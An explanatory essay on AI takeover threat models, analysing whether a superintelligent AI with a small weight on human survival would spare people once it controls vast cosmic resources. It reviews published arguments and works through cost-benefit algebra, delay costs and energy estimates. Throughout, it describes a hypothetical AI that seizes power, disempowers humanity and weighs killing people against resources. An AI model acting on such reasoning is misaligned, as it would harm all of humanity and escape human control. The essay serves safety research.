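# Can a small weight on human survival hold when an AI's resources become vast?

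## A small weight on human survival in a very powerful AI

AI takeover usually refers to an outcome in which AI systems seize effectively all power over Earth's future, against their developers' intentions. Researchers who worry about takeover disagree about what would happen afterwards to the people then alive. Some expect everyone to die. Others think many people might survive, shut out of every large decision, because an AI whose goals are mostly alien could still care a little about humans and would lose very little by leaving them alive. Much of the disagreement is about how much difference a little care would make in an agent that could otherwise have almost everything.

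The standard way to make "a little care" precise is to model the AI's preferences as a weighted sum of goals. Suppose an AI wants to prove theorems and build telescopes and, much less strongly, wants humans to stay alive. It scores every future it could bring about on each goal, multiplies each score by that goal's weight, adds up the results and chooses the future with the highest total. The human-protection term is the part of the sum that favours humans, and its weight is how much it counts relative to the AI's other goals. No real system has to contain such a list. Developers train AIs rather than specify their goals, and nobody can read an AI's goals directly from its internals. The sum describes how an agent with reasonably consistent preferences trades one thing against another, and it may fit a real AI badly.

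An indifferent AI gives human survival a weight of exactly zero. It bears people no ill will, but any gain from killing them would be reason enough to do it, even a single joule of energy. If an AI cares slightly, it gives human survival a positive weight, and the gain would be reason enough only if it were worth more to the AI than that weight.

### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) considers an AI that gives human survival no weight. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares argues that living things hold usable energy, so an AI that burned them would carry out its plans faster, whatever those plans were.

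Soares argues that an AI would have reason to take the energy in Earth's forests and animals, despite the common objection that the rest of the solar system holds far more. The AI can take both, and each source is worth collecting if it contains more energy than collecting it requires. The AI could also kill people without touching them. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the star's whole output, Earth would freeze.

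Soares adds a motive unrelated to energy, the threat of a rival AI. Humans who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier for the AI than monitoring them well enough to rule this out.

According to Soares, humans have not wiped out cows because nobody yet has the skill to turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. He finds horses a more telling example. Their numbers fell steeply after the car arrived, and those that lost their economic use are still around because some people like horses. An AI that liked having humans around would keep them for the same reason.

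The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that an AI might care a little, as Soares recognizes. He declined to argue the point at length, but he said that making an AI care even "a tiny bit" is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Alignment means giving an AI goals that match what people want, and Soares means care that lasts after the AI has become extremely capable and has thought its own values through. He points readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal, so an AI does not become kind merely by becoming smart. The fragility of value is the idea that human values have many parts and that leaving out one of them can ruin the result.

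Yudkowsky took the same position that year in a Q&A for the podcast Bankless. According to the *Transcript*, he agreed that an AI would need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. He then compared the task to writing a computer system that behaves like Windows 11 a tiny part of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. On this view, making the weight large enough is the easy part, and most of the work is getting a term that refers to the right thing at all.

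### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments under Soares's post and asked him to quantify how much more an AI could get by killing everyone. Christiano guessed a billionth or less of the resources it could eventually have. He thought burning the biosphere hardly matters on that scale, and that most of what the AI would lose by keeping people alive comes from expanding industry a little more slowly so that Earth stays habitable while it does so.

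If the gain is that small, Christiano argued, then even tiny preferences about humans will outweigh it, whichever way they point. An AI that faintly likes people would spare them and one that faintly dislikes them might not, but the spare energy it could gain wouldn't decide the outcome in either case. He also thought that AIs were likely to have such faint preferences. Humans spend resources on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Preferences form messily, and he knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made it.

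He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He expected most of that danger to come from sources such as war between rival AI systems, or an AI too weak to seize power without mass killing. He also listed AIs whose preferences conflict with human survival for reasons unrelated to resources, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant datacentre. He thought death through sheer indifference was possible but less likely than any of these.

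Soares and Christiano were partly addressing different questions. Soares had argued about what follows if the weight is zero, and Christiano doubted that it is zero. Soares repeated in his answer that the post was not meant to show that AIs won't care. But they also disagreed about whether a small weight would spare humans. Soares allowed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he did not count as sparing anyone. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it to suit their own tastes.

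### One planet and billions of galaxies

Christiano's reply depends on the gain from killing humans being a tiny share of everything the AI stands to get. That total may be very large, which is a problem for his reply.

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and distant galaxies are moving out of range of any spacecraft that could leave Earth, even one travelling at close to the speed of light. The galaxies still within range make up the reachable universe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 forum post that draws on a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, puts their number at about 4 billion. A civilisation that sets out later can reach fewer of them. Soares relied on this when he argued that even the small speed-up from burning the biosphere would translate into extra galaxies.

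An AI that could never leave Earth would lose only some production if it slowed its factories for a while to keep the air breathable. An AI about to set out for billions of galaxies would also lose whatever moved out of its reach during the same delay. That loss is still a minute share of the total, but it may be large in absolute terms, since a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies, and a galaxy like ours has something like a hundred billion stars.

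Suppose the human-protection term is worth a fixed quantity of other goods to the AI, however rich the AI becomes. On a single planet, that quantity could easily exceed what the AI gives up by leaving humans alive or free. With galaxies at stake, the AI gives up more by sparing humans, but the term is still worth the same, so the AI may now do better by its own values if it kills them.

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) imagines an AI of this kind, which would trade one person's life for a thousandth of what it can make out of one star. The lives of everyone on Earth are then worth about eight million stars to it. That is far more than the solar system but, as the commenter points out, far less than the whole reachable universe. The commenter thinks this AI would slow down a little and spare people. On the commenter's own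 numbers, though, it would do so only if it lost less than eight million stars by slowing down, which is a small fraction of one ordinary galaxy. An AI whose care for people grew with its resources would avoid this problem, but which kind of care a real AI would have is disputed.

It also matters whether the weight protects survival or autonomy, since the two may require different sacrifices from the AI. Survival means that the people now alive go on living in some form. Autonomy means that they also run their own affairs, with room to grow and to make choices the AI would not have made for them. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little motivation to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He ranks preserving the Earth as the greatest sacrifice for the AI, followed by keeping people's bodies alive without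 preserving the Earth, and then by uploading their minds. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a world in which humanity survives, perhaps very comfortably, but never gets more than a sliver of the cosmos or any control over the rest. If Soares is right about rivals, leaving people truly free would require the AI to give up some safety as well as time and materials, since free people could build another superintelligence. A weight large enough to secure survival might therefore be too small to secure freedom.

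### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The scale problem got little attention in the 2023 exchanges, but it does appear in the thread *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*. A comment there, whose writer gives Christiano's 50% figure as their own, lists several ways an AI might kill people despite caring about them a bit. One is that the AI has "scope-sensitive preferences for which not killing humans is a meaningful cost". A scope-sensitive AI, in this sense, keeps valuing additional resources however many it already has. So the side that relied on tiny preferences had noticed the difficulty, though the comment does not pursue it.

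In September 2024, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* brought the argument to a wider public. In it, Yudkowsky disputed a claim popular among advocates of faster AI development, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's light to a trivial sum in the fortune of the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Arnault does not give a stranger that sum just because he wouldn't notice the loss. Yudkowsky wrote that Arnault could spend it on something he wanted, but that this would depend almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on the size of his fortune.

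Yudkowsky clarified that he was refuting only the inference that a big solar system makes Earth safe even if the AI doesn't care at all. The analogy doesn't cover an AI with "some fondness" for something living on Earth, so it mostly isn't a reply to Christiano, though readers have often taken it as one. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to instil such fondness, but calls that "a different and longer argument".

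He and Soares made a version of the longer argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fifth chapter discusses why an AI wouldn't leave humans alone in such a big universe. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, says a central point is that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. The fullest treatment is a companion page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which gives the short answer "Not in the way that matters."

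Their reasoning there counts against the weighted-sum picture itself, or at least against using it for reassurance. They argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all human values at a low weight. Suppose an AI does acquire a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences will distort that one, much as human lovers of nature would remove the parasites if they had the power. The phrase also has many readings. The AI might grant every wish within some energy budget until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, or it might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They offer these as illustrations but expect something stranger. If they are right, comparing the weight with the resources needed for human survival is not enough, because even a heavily weighted term may protect something no human would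 recognise as survival.

Greenblatt's notes came out in the same year. He originally wrote them to explain why he expected more deaths and a higher chance of extinction than someone else did, and he added that they were also relevant to the discussion around the book. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Soares that if AIs hold all the power and have no motive to keep people alive, everyone dies, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he puts the chance that at least a small motive exists at perhaps 85%. It might be the AI's own preference, or it might come from powerful outsiders who would compensate the AI for sparing humans. After allowing for the ways a small motive could fail, he estimates an expected death toll of roughly 50% of people after a takeover and about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He calls the notes low-effort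 and the subject very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses. He also says that survival on these terms would still leave humanity disempowered and the long-run future much worse.

Discussion continued into 2026, when Levin wrote in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that the notes had stimulated "a lot of interesting discussion" the previous autumn. Some of the disagreement is about whether only some people would die or everyone would. One view is that a death toll in between is improbable, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them.

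A commenter on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that Greenblatt treated caring slightly about humans as if it meant giving them a slight share of resources. Even one galaxy in a billion, the commenter argued, is an entire galaxy that the AI could use for something it likes better. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up that small share, however large it is in absolute terms. He agreed that there is another type of caring "which gets divided out by vast cosmic scale".

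## When a fixed weight is outbid

Whether the AI spares people depends on how much the human-protection term is worth to it compared with what it would lose by acting on that term. A little algebra shows when the size of the universe affects the answer.

### The comparison

Suppose the AI scores each possible future as

w·s + V(x)

Here s is 1 if the AI spares humans and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight. x is the resources left over for the AI's other goals, and V(x) is how much the AI values having them. R is the achievable stakes, meaning everything the AI could get if it acted without regard to humans, and c is what the AI gives up by sparing humans.

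If the AI kills everyone, it scores V(R). If it spares them, it scores w + V(R − c). So it spares them only if

w ≥ V(R) − V(R − c)

The right-hand side is the value the AI loses by having c fewer resources to use. The AI would look for the arrangement that makes s equal 1 with the fewest resources, so c is the least it must use to spare people by its own standard. That arrangement may fall far short of preserving the Earth.

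The simplest version of V is linear, which means that each unit of resources is worth the same amount, v, however many units the AI already has. The loss from giving up c is then just v times c, and the rule becomes

w ≥ v·c

The reader's comment on Redwood Research's notes describes an AI that loses one point for each death and gains 1,000 for each star. For this AI, w is 8 billion points and v is 1,000 points per star, so everyone's lives are worth 8 million stars. (The commenter deducts points for killing where the rule adds points for sparing, but the result is the same because only the gap between the two options matters.) The commenter considers an AI like this unlikely, at about 1%, but it makes the calculations easy.

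### A price that stays the same

R does not appear in the linear rule. Suppose the example AI must give up one solar system, which has one star, to spare humans. It loses 1,000 points and keeps 8 billion, so it comes out 7,999,999,000 points ahead whether it could otherwise have ten stars or every star in the reachable universe. If it had to give up a whole galaxy, about 10^11 stars, it would kill everyone, because the galaxy is worth 12,500 times as many points as human survival. This is true however many other galaxies the AI could have.

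An AI's vast gains are not enough by themselves to override a small weight on human survival, because the galaxies it gets whether or not it spares humanity appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel.

Wealth doesn't help humans either, at least when V is linear, because the AI then values its last star exactly as much as its first. Even with billions of galaxies, it would be no more willing to let people keep a solar system. In the commenter's example, the AI gains 10 points from a star that humans use in their own way and 1,000 from a star it uses itself. It would lose 990 points on every star it gave away, so it would keep people alive but never give them a spare star, however many it had. By contrast, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes AIs whose utility (the score they give an outcome) rises with resources at a decreasing rate. For such an AI, giving up the same resources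 lowers its utility less the richer it gets.

Another commenter, on the forum copy of Redwood Research's notes, frames the choice the same way. The AI can have galaxies of computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) plus one solar system with humans in it, or the same galaxies plus one more solar system of computronium and no humans. The commenter thinks the AI would take the extra solar system of computronium, and supports this with a rough estimate. A person weighing 80 kilograms might need 100 times that mass to live in minimal comfort. At 10^35 operations per second per kilogram, that mass could do about 10^39 operations in each second of the person's life, which would take all the computers that now exist some 3 billion years.

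The commenter thinks this rules out any future for people who have not become software. But the estimate gives only the number of operations the AI would lose by keeping a person alive, which looks enormous because operations are such a small unit. It doesn't show how many operations the AI would be willing to give up for a person. In the units of the worked example, 8 billion people at 8,000 kilograms each take up about 6×10^13 kilograms, or roughly 3×10^-17 of the Sun's mass. An AI willing to give up 8 million stars would easily give up that much mass.

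The total an AI could achieve therefore matters only if what it gives up by sparing humans depends on that total. Sparing them might delay the AI's expansion and so lose it a fraction of everything it could reach. Survivors might create a risk that the AI loses everything. Or the weight might be defined as a share of the achievable total, in which case the loss must be measured as a share too.

### A delay that costs a fraction of everything

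Suppose that sparing humans costs the AI a fixed fraction ε of its achievable stakes, so that c = ε·R. Delay is the usual reason to expect this. The linear rule is now w ≥ v·ε·R, with R back in it. The AI spares humans only as long as

R ≤ w/(v·ε)

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably take at most one billionth of long-run resources. If ε is one billionth, the example AI breaks even at 8 million divided by one billionth, which is 8×10^15 stars, or about 80,000 galaxies.

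| Achievable stakes | Number of stars | Price at one billionth | Value of the term | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | a billionth of a star | 8 million stars | Spares humans |
| One galaxy | 10^11 | 100 stars | 8 million stars | Spares humans |
| 80,000 galaxies | 8×10^15 | 8 million stars | 8 million stars | Breaks even |
| 4 billion galaxies | 4×10^20 | 400 billion stars (4 galaxies) | 8 million stars | Kills humans |

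If the AI had to give up a whole galaxy to keep humans alive, that loss would outweigh the term for human survival. Having one galaxy at stake is not nearly enough to do so, because the AI gives up only a billionth of what is at stake.

If the AI would lose one billionth of its reachable resources by waiting a year, then with 4 billion galaxies in reach, that loss is 50,000 times what the term for human survival is worth. The AI would be willing to wait about ten minutes for the whole of humanity. Christiano's comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* gives hours or days as the shortest delay that anybody's picture of AI progress would suggest. Even if a year's wait lost only one trillionth, the break-even point would rise to just 80 million galaxies, one-fiftieth of the 4 billion in reach.

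Because the commenter counts deaths one by one, the AI in the example could also spare some people and abandon others. A million people in remote places are worth 1,000 stars to this AI, so at the same rate of loss it would leave them behind if collecting them added more than about a tenth of a second of delay. The all-or-nothing s in the rule leaves out this possibility, which would matter if some people took much longer than others to bring to safety.

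Holding the fraction constant is a simplification, and it is least accurate in the upper rows of the table. Gravity binds the Milky Way to its nearest neighbours, so an AI that could never travel further would lose none of those galaxies by waiting, only the starlight it failed to collect in the meantime. Expansion puts the most distant reachable galaxies out of reach first, so an AI that can travel very far loses the most from delay. The formula's answer changes at 80,000 galaxies, but a real AI with those numbers might switch at a different point. The bottom row is more reliable because Greenblatt estimated a share of everything the AIs could eventually reach.

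The achievable stakes include resources the AI expects to gain later. An AI that runs in a few datacentres and has never launched a spacecraft would still face the full loss from delay if it expected to reach the galaxies eventually. It wouldn't need to be sure of reaching them, because with a linear V, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a galaxy is worth a hundredth of a galaxy. If the example AI thought it had better than a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting all 4 billion galaxies, and otherwise expected to get very little, it would do better by its own values to kill everyone than to accept the delay.

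Greenblatt and a reader worked out much of this structure in the comments on the forum copy of Redwood Research's notes. The reader had doubted that an AI would give up nearly as little by keeping people physically alive as by storing them digitally. Greenblatt answered that, for a patient AI with linear returns, the main loss in either case is a small delay at the start, while it moves people into shelters or scans them. Giving humans an entire star after a few decades would take almost nothing from the AI by comparison. The reader came to agree that the main issue was how much the AI slows down at first and how much it values what it loses, but still thought the total loss was very large, since so many galaxies would become unreachable.

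Both are right on the numbers in the worked example. The delay loses 400 billion stars, which outweighs the term for human survival. Keeping people on one star afterwards uses only that star, which is far too little to outweigh it. So this kind of AI is dangerous mostly at the beginning, when a delay still loses galaxies. If it got through that period without killing everyone, perhaps because it overestimated how long its preparations would take, it would have little reason to kill them later for resources.

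### Impatient AIs

An AI might also dislike delay for its own sake. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence with a non-zero discount rate, meaning it values things less the later they arrive, might prioritize achieving its immediate goals quickly over a slight concern for humanity's long-term survival. Greenblatt makes a similar exception for AIs that would lose much more than a millionth of what they value if delayed by a month.

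Impatience raises the fraction of its total that an AI loses by waiting, but it also shrinks the total. An AI that counts everything 1% less for each year of waiting loses about one part in 1,200 of its total from a month's delay, nearly a million times more than one billionth. But at that rate, a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach is worth practically nothing to the AI now. It cares about the stars it can use within the next few centuries, and there are only some hundreds of thousands of stars within 300 light years of Earth. The human-protection term is worth 8 million stars to this AI, more than all of those nearby stars together, so it would spare people.

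This assumes that the deaths count in full because they would happen at once. But the comment is about *long-term* survival, which an impatient AI would discount along with everything else, so the value it places on survival could shrink as fast as the value it places on the galaxies. Impatience is also more dangerous if the AI's care for people is a share of its resources. For an AI with a fixed weight, the worst discount rate is a mild one, low enough that distant galaxies keep much of their value. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely, since an impatient AI gains less from a takeover that takes time and has more reason to accept a deal with humans.

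### A small chance of losing everything

Suppose now that sparing humans takes no time and no materials, but leaves a probability p that the survivors will eventually cost the AI everything it could have had, for example by building a rival superintelligence. If the AI spares them, its expected score is w + (1 − p)·v·R. If it kills them, its score is v·R. It therefore spares them only if

w ≥ p·v·R

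This has the same form as the delay rule, with the probability of ruin in place of the fraction lost. At 4 billion galaxies, the example AI would accept a risk of at most 2×10^-14, or about one in fifty trillion.

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called the danger from surviving humans a rounding error for a very powerful AI. He thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it. That is reassuring if the AI values resources as shares of its total, but much less so for the AI in the example. A trillionth of 4 billion galaxies is 400 million stars, fifty times what its term for human survival is worth, before counting any remaining risk. But Christiano said "much less" in both places, and a serious inconvenience is far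 short of losing everything, so his estimates don't settle whether this AI would kill people.

Much of the work of guarding people takes the same resources however high the stakes are. Another commenter in the same thread points out that several superintelligent AI guards for every human would need few resources compared with feeding the humans. The AI would have the same robots and software everywhere else anyway. It doesn't need more equipment to guard 8 billion people just because it has more galaxies.

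An AI with more at stake has more reason to lower the risk that remains after it guards against people. How many more resources this takes depends on how well guarding works. Suppose each additional unit of resources used for guarding cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. Lowering the risk from one in a billion to one in fifty trillion then takes about five more units, and an AI with ten times as much at stake needs only one more than that. The total grows so slowly that a fixed weight on human survival could still outweigh it even if the AI's resources spanned the whole reachable universe. But if guarding can't remove some of the risk, for instance because the AI might have misjudged what people can do, the expected loss from sparing them is again a fraction of everything the AI has at stake.

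### Weights stated as shares

Many of the numbers in this debate are shares. Greenblatt's slight caring, for instance, is a willingness to allocate somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of resources. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the companion page to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, imagine for the sake of argument an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on people. To use such a weight in the comparison, let φ be the share of the achievable stakes that the AI would give up. In stars, that is φ·R, and the linear rule becomes

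φ ≥ c/R

Both sides of the comparison are now shares. If sparing humans takes a fixed number of stars, the AI is more likely to spare them as R grows, because those stars become a smaller share of the total. If it takes a fixed fraction ε, then R cancels and the AI spares humans whenever φ is at least ε, at any scale.

Whether a small weight on human survival is enough depends on how it compares with what the AI would lose by sparing people, with both measured as shares of the same total. An AI might be willing to give up a trillionth of everything to spare people. One solar system is about one part in 4×10^20 of the reachable universe, so if that were the whole loss, the weight would exceed it by a factor of 400 million. If sparing people meant a delay that lost the AI a billionth of everything, the loss would exceed the weight by a factor of a thousand.

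Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take more like a trillionth. An AI at the top of his range of slight caring would devote enough resources to preserve the Earth even if that took a full billionth. One at the bottom would devote enough to keep the uploads, but could preserve the Earth only if that took much less than a billionth.

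A share is also meaningful only if we say what it is a share of. The example AI would give up at most 8 million stars for humans, whether one galaxy or 4 billion are at stake. That is about one part in 12,500 of a galaxy like ours, but one part in fifty trillion of 4 billion galaxies. Somebody who watched this AI make choices with one galaxy at stake might wrongly conclude that it gives humans a steady share of what it has, and expect it to set aside hundreds of thousands of galaxies in the larger case.

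### The same problem in low-impact AI

Researchers had already met this trade-off when they tried to design AIs that do their jobs without disturbing much else. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes an AI with an active goal, such as curing cancer or filtering spam, and a penalty for changing the world. The AI maximises its score on the goal minus μ times the penalty, where μ is a scaling factor. Much like the weight on human survival, μ sets how much the AI would have to gain before it accepted a large impact.

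If the goal had no upper limit, a big enough gain could outweigh any impact, whatever value the designers chose for μ. The low-impact framework therefore caps how much the AI can score on its goal, at a level that isn't too hard to get close to, and leaves the penalty uncapped. In the worked example, this would mean capping the value of everything else at 8 billion points. The AI could then never give up more by protecting humans than the human-protection term is worth, however many galaxies were at stake. But in the low-impact framework the designers choose the AI's goal, whereas an AI that has taken over against its developers' intentions has whatever goals training happened to give it.

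Choosing the penalty factor is hard even for a designer with full control. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that an AI with too high a factor does nothing, while one with too low a factor may cause a large unintended impact. In principle, the designer can start with a very high factor and lower it until the AI completes the task. But according to the review, how to use such a penalty as a satisfactory constraint is still an open problem.

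That tuning becomes less informative as the stakes grow. A designer can only observe the AI at the scale of the tests. With the numbers in the table, the example AI spares people at every scale up to 80,000 galaxies, so in any test on Earth it would make the same choices as an AI that would never kill people for resources.

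## The cost of keeping humans alive

The AI in the worked example would give up a whole solar system for humanity, but would accept a delay of only minutes. Whether it kills people therefore depends on what it would have to give up to spare them, which may include energy, materials, time and safety. Rivals and wars can greatly increase that sacrifice. If the AI is already secure against humans and rivals, the remaining losses are physical, and some are easy to estimate.

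### Energy

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Both figures appear in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the Sun's output as 3.8×10^26 watts, so 800 gigawatts is about one part in 475 trillion of it.

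The 100 watts covers only what a body burns. Growing food takes much more energy, because crops turn very little light into something edible. If the AI grew the food under lamps and 99% of the energy was wasted, it would need a hundred times as much power. For comparison, *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts.

| What the AI leaves to humans | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
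|---|---|---|
| Energy for 8 billion bodies | 8×10^11 | 1 part in 475 trillion |
| Humanity's present power use | 1.2×10^13 | 1 part in 32 trillion |
| Food grown under lamps, with 99% waste | 8×10^13 | 1 part in 5 trillion |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7×10^17 | 1 part in 2.2 billion |

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault uses the last row. Arnault had $170 billion, and the Earth's share of sunlight corresponds to $77.18 of that. The book's website gives a similar example: keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would cost almost nothing, but you still don't do it.

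Neither example covers an AI that cares a little about people. One reader put Arnault's gifts to charity at around $100 million, more than a million times $77.18, and he presumably made them because he cared about the causes. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that wanted people alive could manage it without a large solar system, since the 800 gigawatts needed is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. As a share of the Sun's output, 800 gigawatts is equivalent to about a thirtieth of a cent of Arnault's fortune.

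According to the book's page, an AI would supply the 800 gigawatts only if it cared more about the outcome than about anything else it could do with the power. That is the right test, but an AI with any noticeable weight on human survival would easily pass it. The AI in the example values human survival at 8 billion points and a star at 1,000, which makes all the sunlight that reaches the Earth over the Sun's life worth less than a millionth of a point.

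### The gap, the infrared and the waste heat

The sunlight figure assumes that the AI can collect the rest of the Sun's output without blocking the Earth's sunlight. The usual design for collecting a star's output is a swarm of separate collectors in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building one from Mercury's material, at about Mercury's distance from the Sun.

The book's page raises the problem that collectors closer to the Sun must orbit faster than the Earth does. A fixed hole in the swarm would soon drift out of line. To keep the Earth lit, each collector would have to fold or turn edge-on as it passes between the Earth and the Sun. At Mercury's distance, a collector in the plane of the Earth's orbit would do this about every 116 days, for roughly six and a half hours. An AI that can keep the collectors in an enormous swarm from colliding could probably manage that.

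The gap also lets through about 30,000 times as much light as lands on the Earth. The Sun is over a hundred times as wide as the Earth, so a gap that shows the Earth the whole Sun has to be about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. If the AI caught none of the rest of the light, it would lose one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output, or about $2.3 million in Arnault's terms. It could recover nearly all of this with more collectors further out, or by closing the gap and lighting the Earth with mirrors. The $77.18 figure assumes that it does this well.

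Infrared is a more serious problem. Collectors shed their heat mostly as infrared, and if a complete swarm radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much heat from it as it now receives from the Sun. The Earth would be dark but about as warm as now, whereas Soares expected it to freeze once an AI enclosed the Sun. If the swarm also had a gap to let sunlight through, the Earth would receive about twice as much heat as now. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it absorbs, so doubling the heat would raise the average surface temperature from about 15°C to about 70°C. Water vapor from the oceans would then trap more heat and raise the temperature further.

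The AI could aim the infrared elsewhere, which is possible but would take some resources, according to the book's page. It could also put up a screen that reflects infrared and lets visible light through. If the screen had four times the Earth's cross-section and weighed as much per square metre as Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, it would take less than a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass.

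The third problem is heat from industry on the Earth itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI starts out here, next to oceans it could boil away to cool its computers. The Earth absorbs around 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight, and humanity's 12 trillion watts add about a hundredth of a percent to that. Industry a hundred times larger would add about 1%, which is roughly the heating effect of all the greenhouse gases released since the industrial revolution. Industry ten thousand times larger than today's would double the heat the Earth takes in, as the infrared would. Growing from the first level to the second takes fewer than seven doublings, so an AI whose factories doubled in size every month would take the planet from warm to lethal in about half a year.

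Such an AI soon has to choose between moving people somewhere safe, moving its industry off the Earth, and slowing down.

An AI that wants to reach other galaxies has to move into space anyway. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's entire output would launch probes to every galaxy within range. With only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the same launch would take about 1.5 million years. The AI doesn't need the Earth's matter either, because the swarm that collects the Sun's energy uses only half the mass of Mercury. The Earth is useful to a secure AI mainly as a place to build its first equipment.

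By the same figures, leaving the Earth its one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight would make the six-hour launch about ten millionths of a second longer. Leaving the whole window open, including the part whose light misses the Earth, would add a third of a second. These delays are short because the probes are very light, each carrying a self-copying machine of 30 grams. With machines of 500 tonnes, the heaviest that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, the launch takes up to 11,400 years, and the open window would add about two months. An AI with such heavy probes would have a good reason to catch the light that misses the Earth.

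### What a delay loses

The energy figures support Greenblatt's view that slower industrial expansion is probably the largest part of what an AI would lose by keeping humans alive. The size of that loss depends on how fast galaxies move out of reach.

Ord calculates that a signal leaving the Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything that is within 16.5 billion light years today. Measured in today's distances, this radius shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. He counts about 20 billion galaxies inside the sphere and estimates that about three are lost each year, or thousands of stars every second.

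Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4 billion includes only bright galaxies within range of a probe launched at 99% of the speed of light. It falls to 762 million at 80% of light speed and to 116 million at 50%. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will ever pass about 2×10^21 stars, which is what Ord's 20 billion galaxies would hold at 100 billion stars each. The choice of count changes how many galaxies an AI loses by waiting, but hardly changes the share of them it loses. Ord finds that the proportions are very similar for any speed between 2% and 100% of light speed.

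Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached a compatible figure by a different route. He asked whether people who want as many good future lives as possible should speed up technological development. On his most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could cause would last years or decades. He argued that cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which implies that a year's delay loses at most a billionth of the total.

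The table uses Ord's figures. The last column divides the lost stars among the 8 billion people whom the delay would save.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | Stars lost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 part in 44 trillion | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.25 | 3 |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 3 | 38 |
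| Three years | 1 part in 1.7 billion | 9 | 110 |
| 31 years | 1 part in 160 million | 93 | 1,160 |

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to about two days and a billionth to five years, so a month falls inside Christiano's range. Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, says the delay is probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. At Ord's rate, even a full year's delay would lose well under the billionth that Greenblatt allows. Ord's rate uses astronomy to convert a delay into lost galaxies, but it doesn't establish how long the delay would be. Both estimates of the delay are guesses, and nobody has a model of AI-run industry good enough to check them.

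The loss from an early pause doesn't compound, even though industry grows exponentially. If the AI stops for a month and then resumes from the same point, every later step, including the launch, happens a month late. The loss is also smaller if the AI would have waited for other reasons. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. An AI might well spend its first years improving its designs, and people could move to safety during that time. This works only if the research doesn't need the factories.

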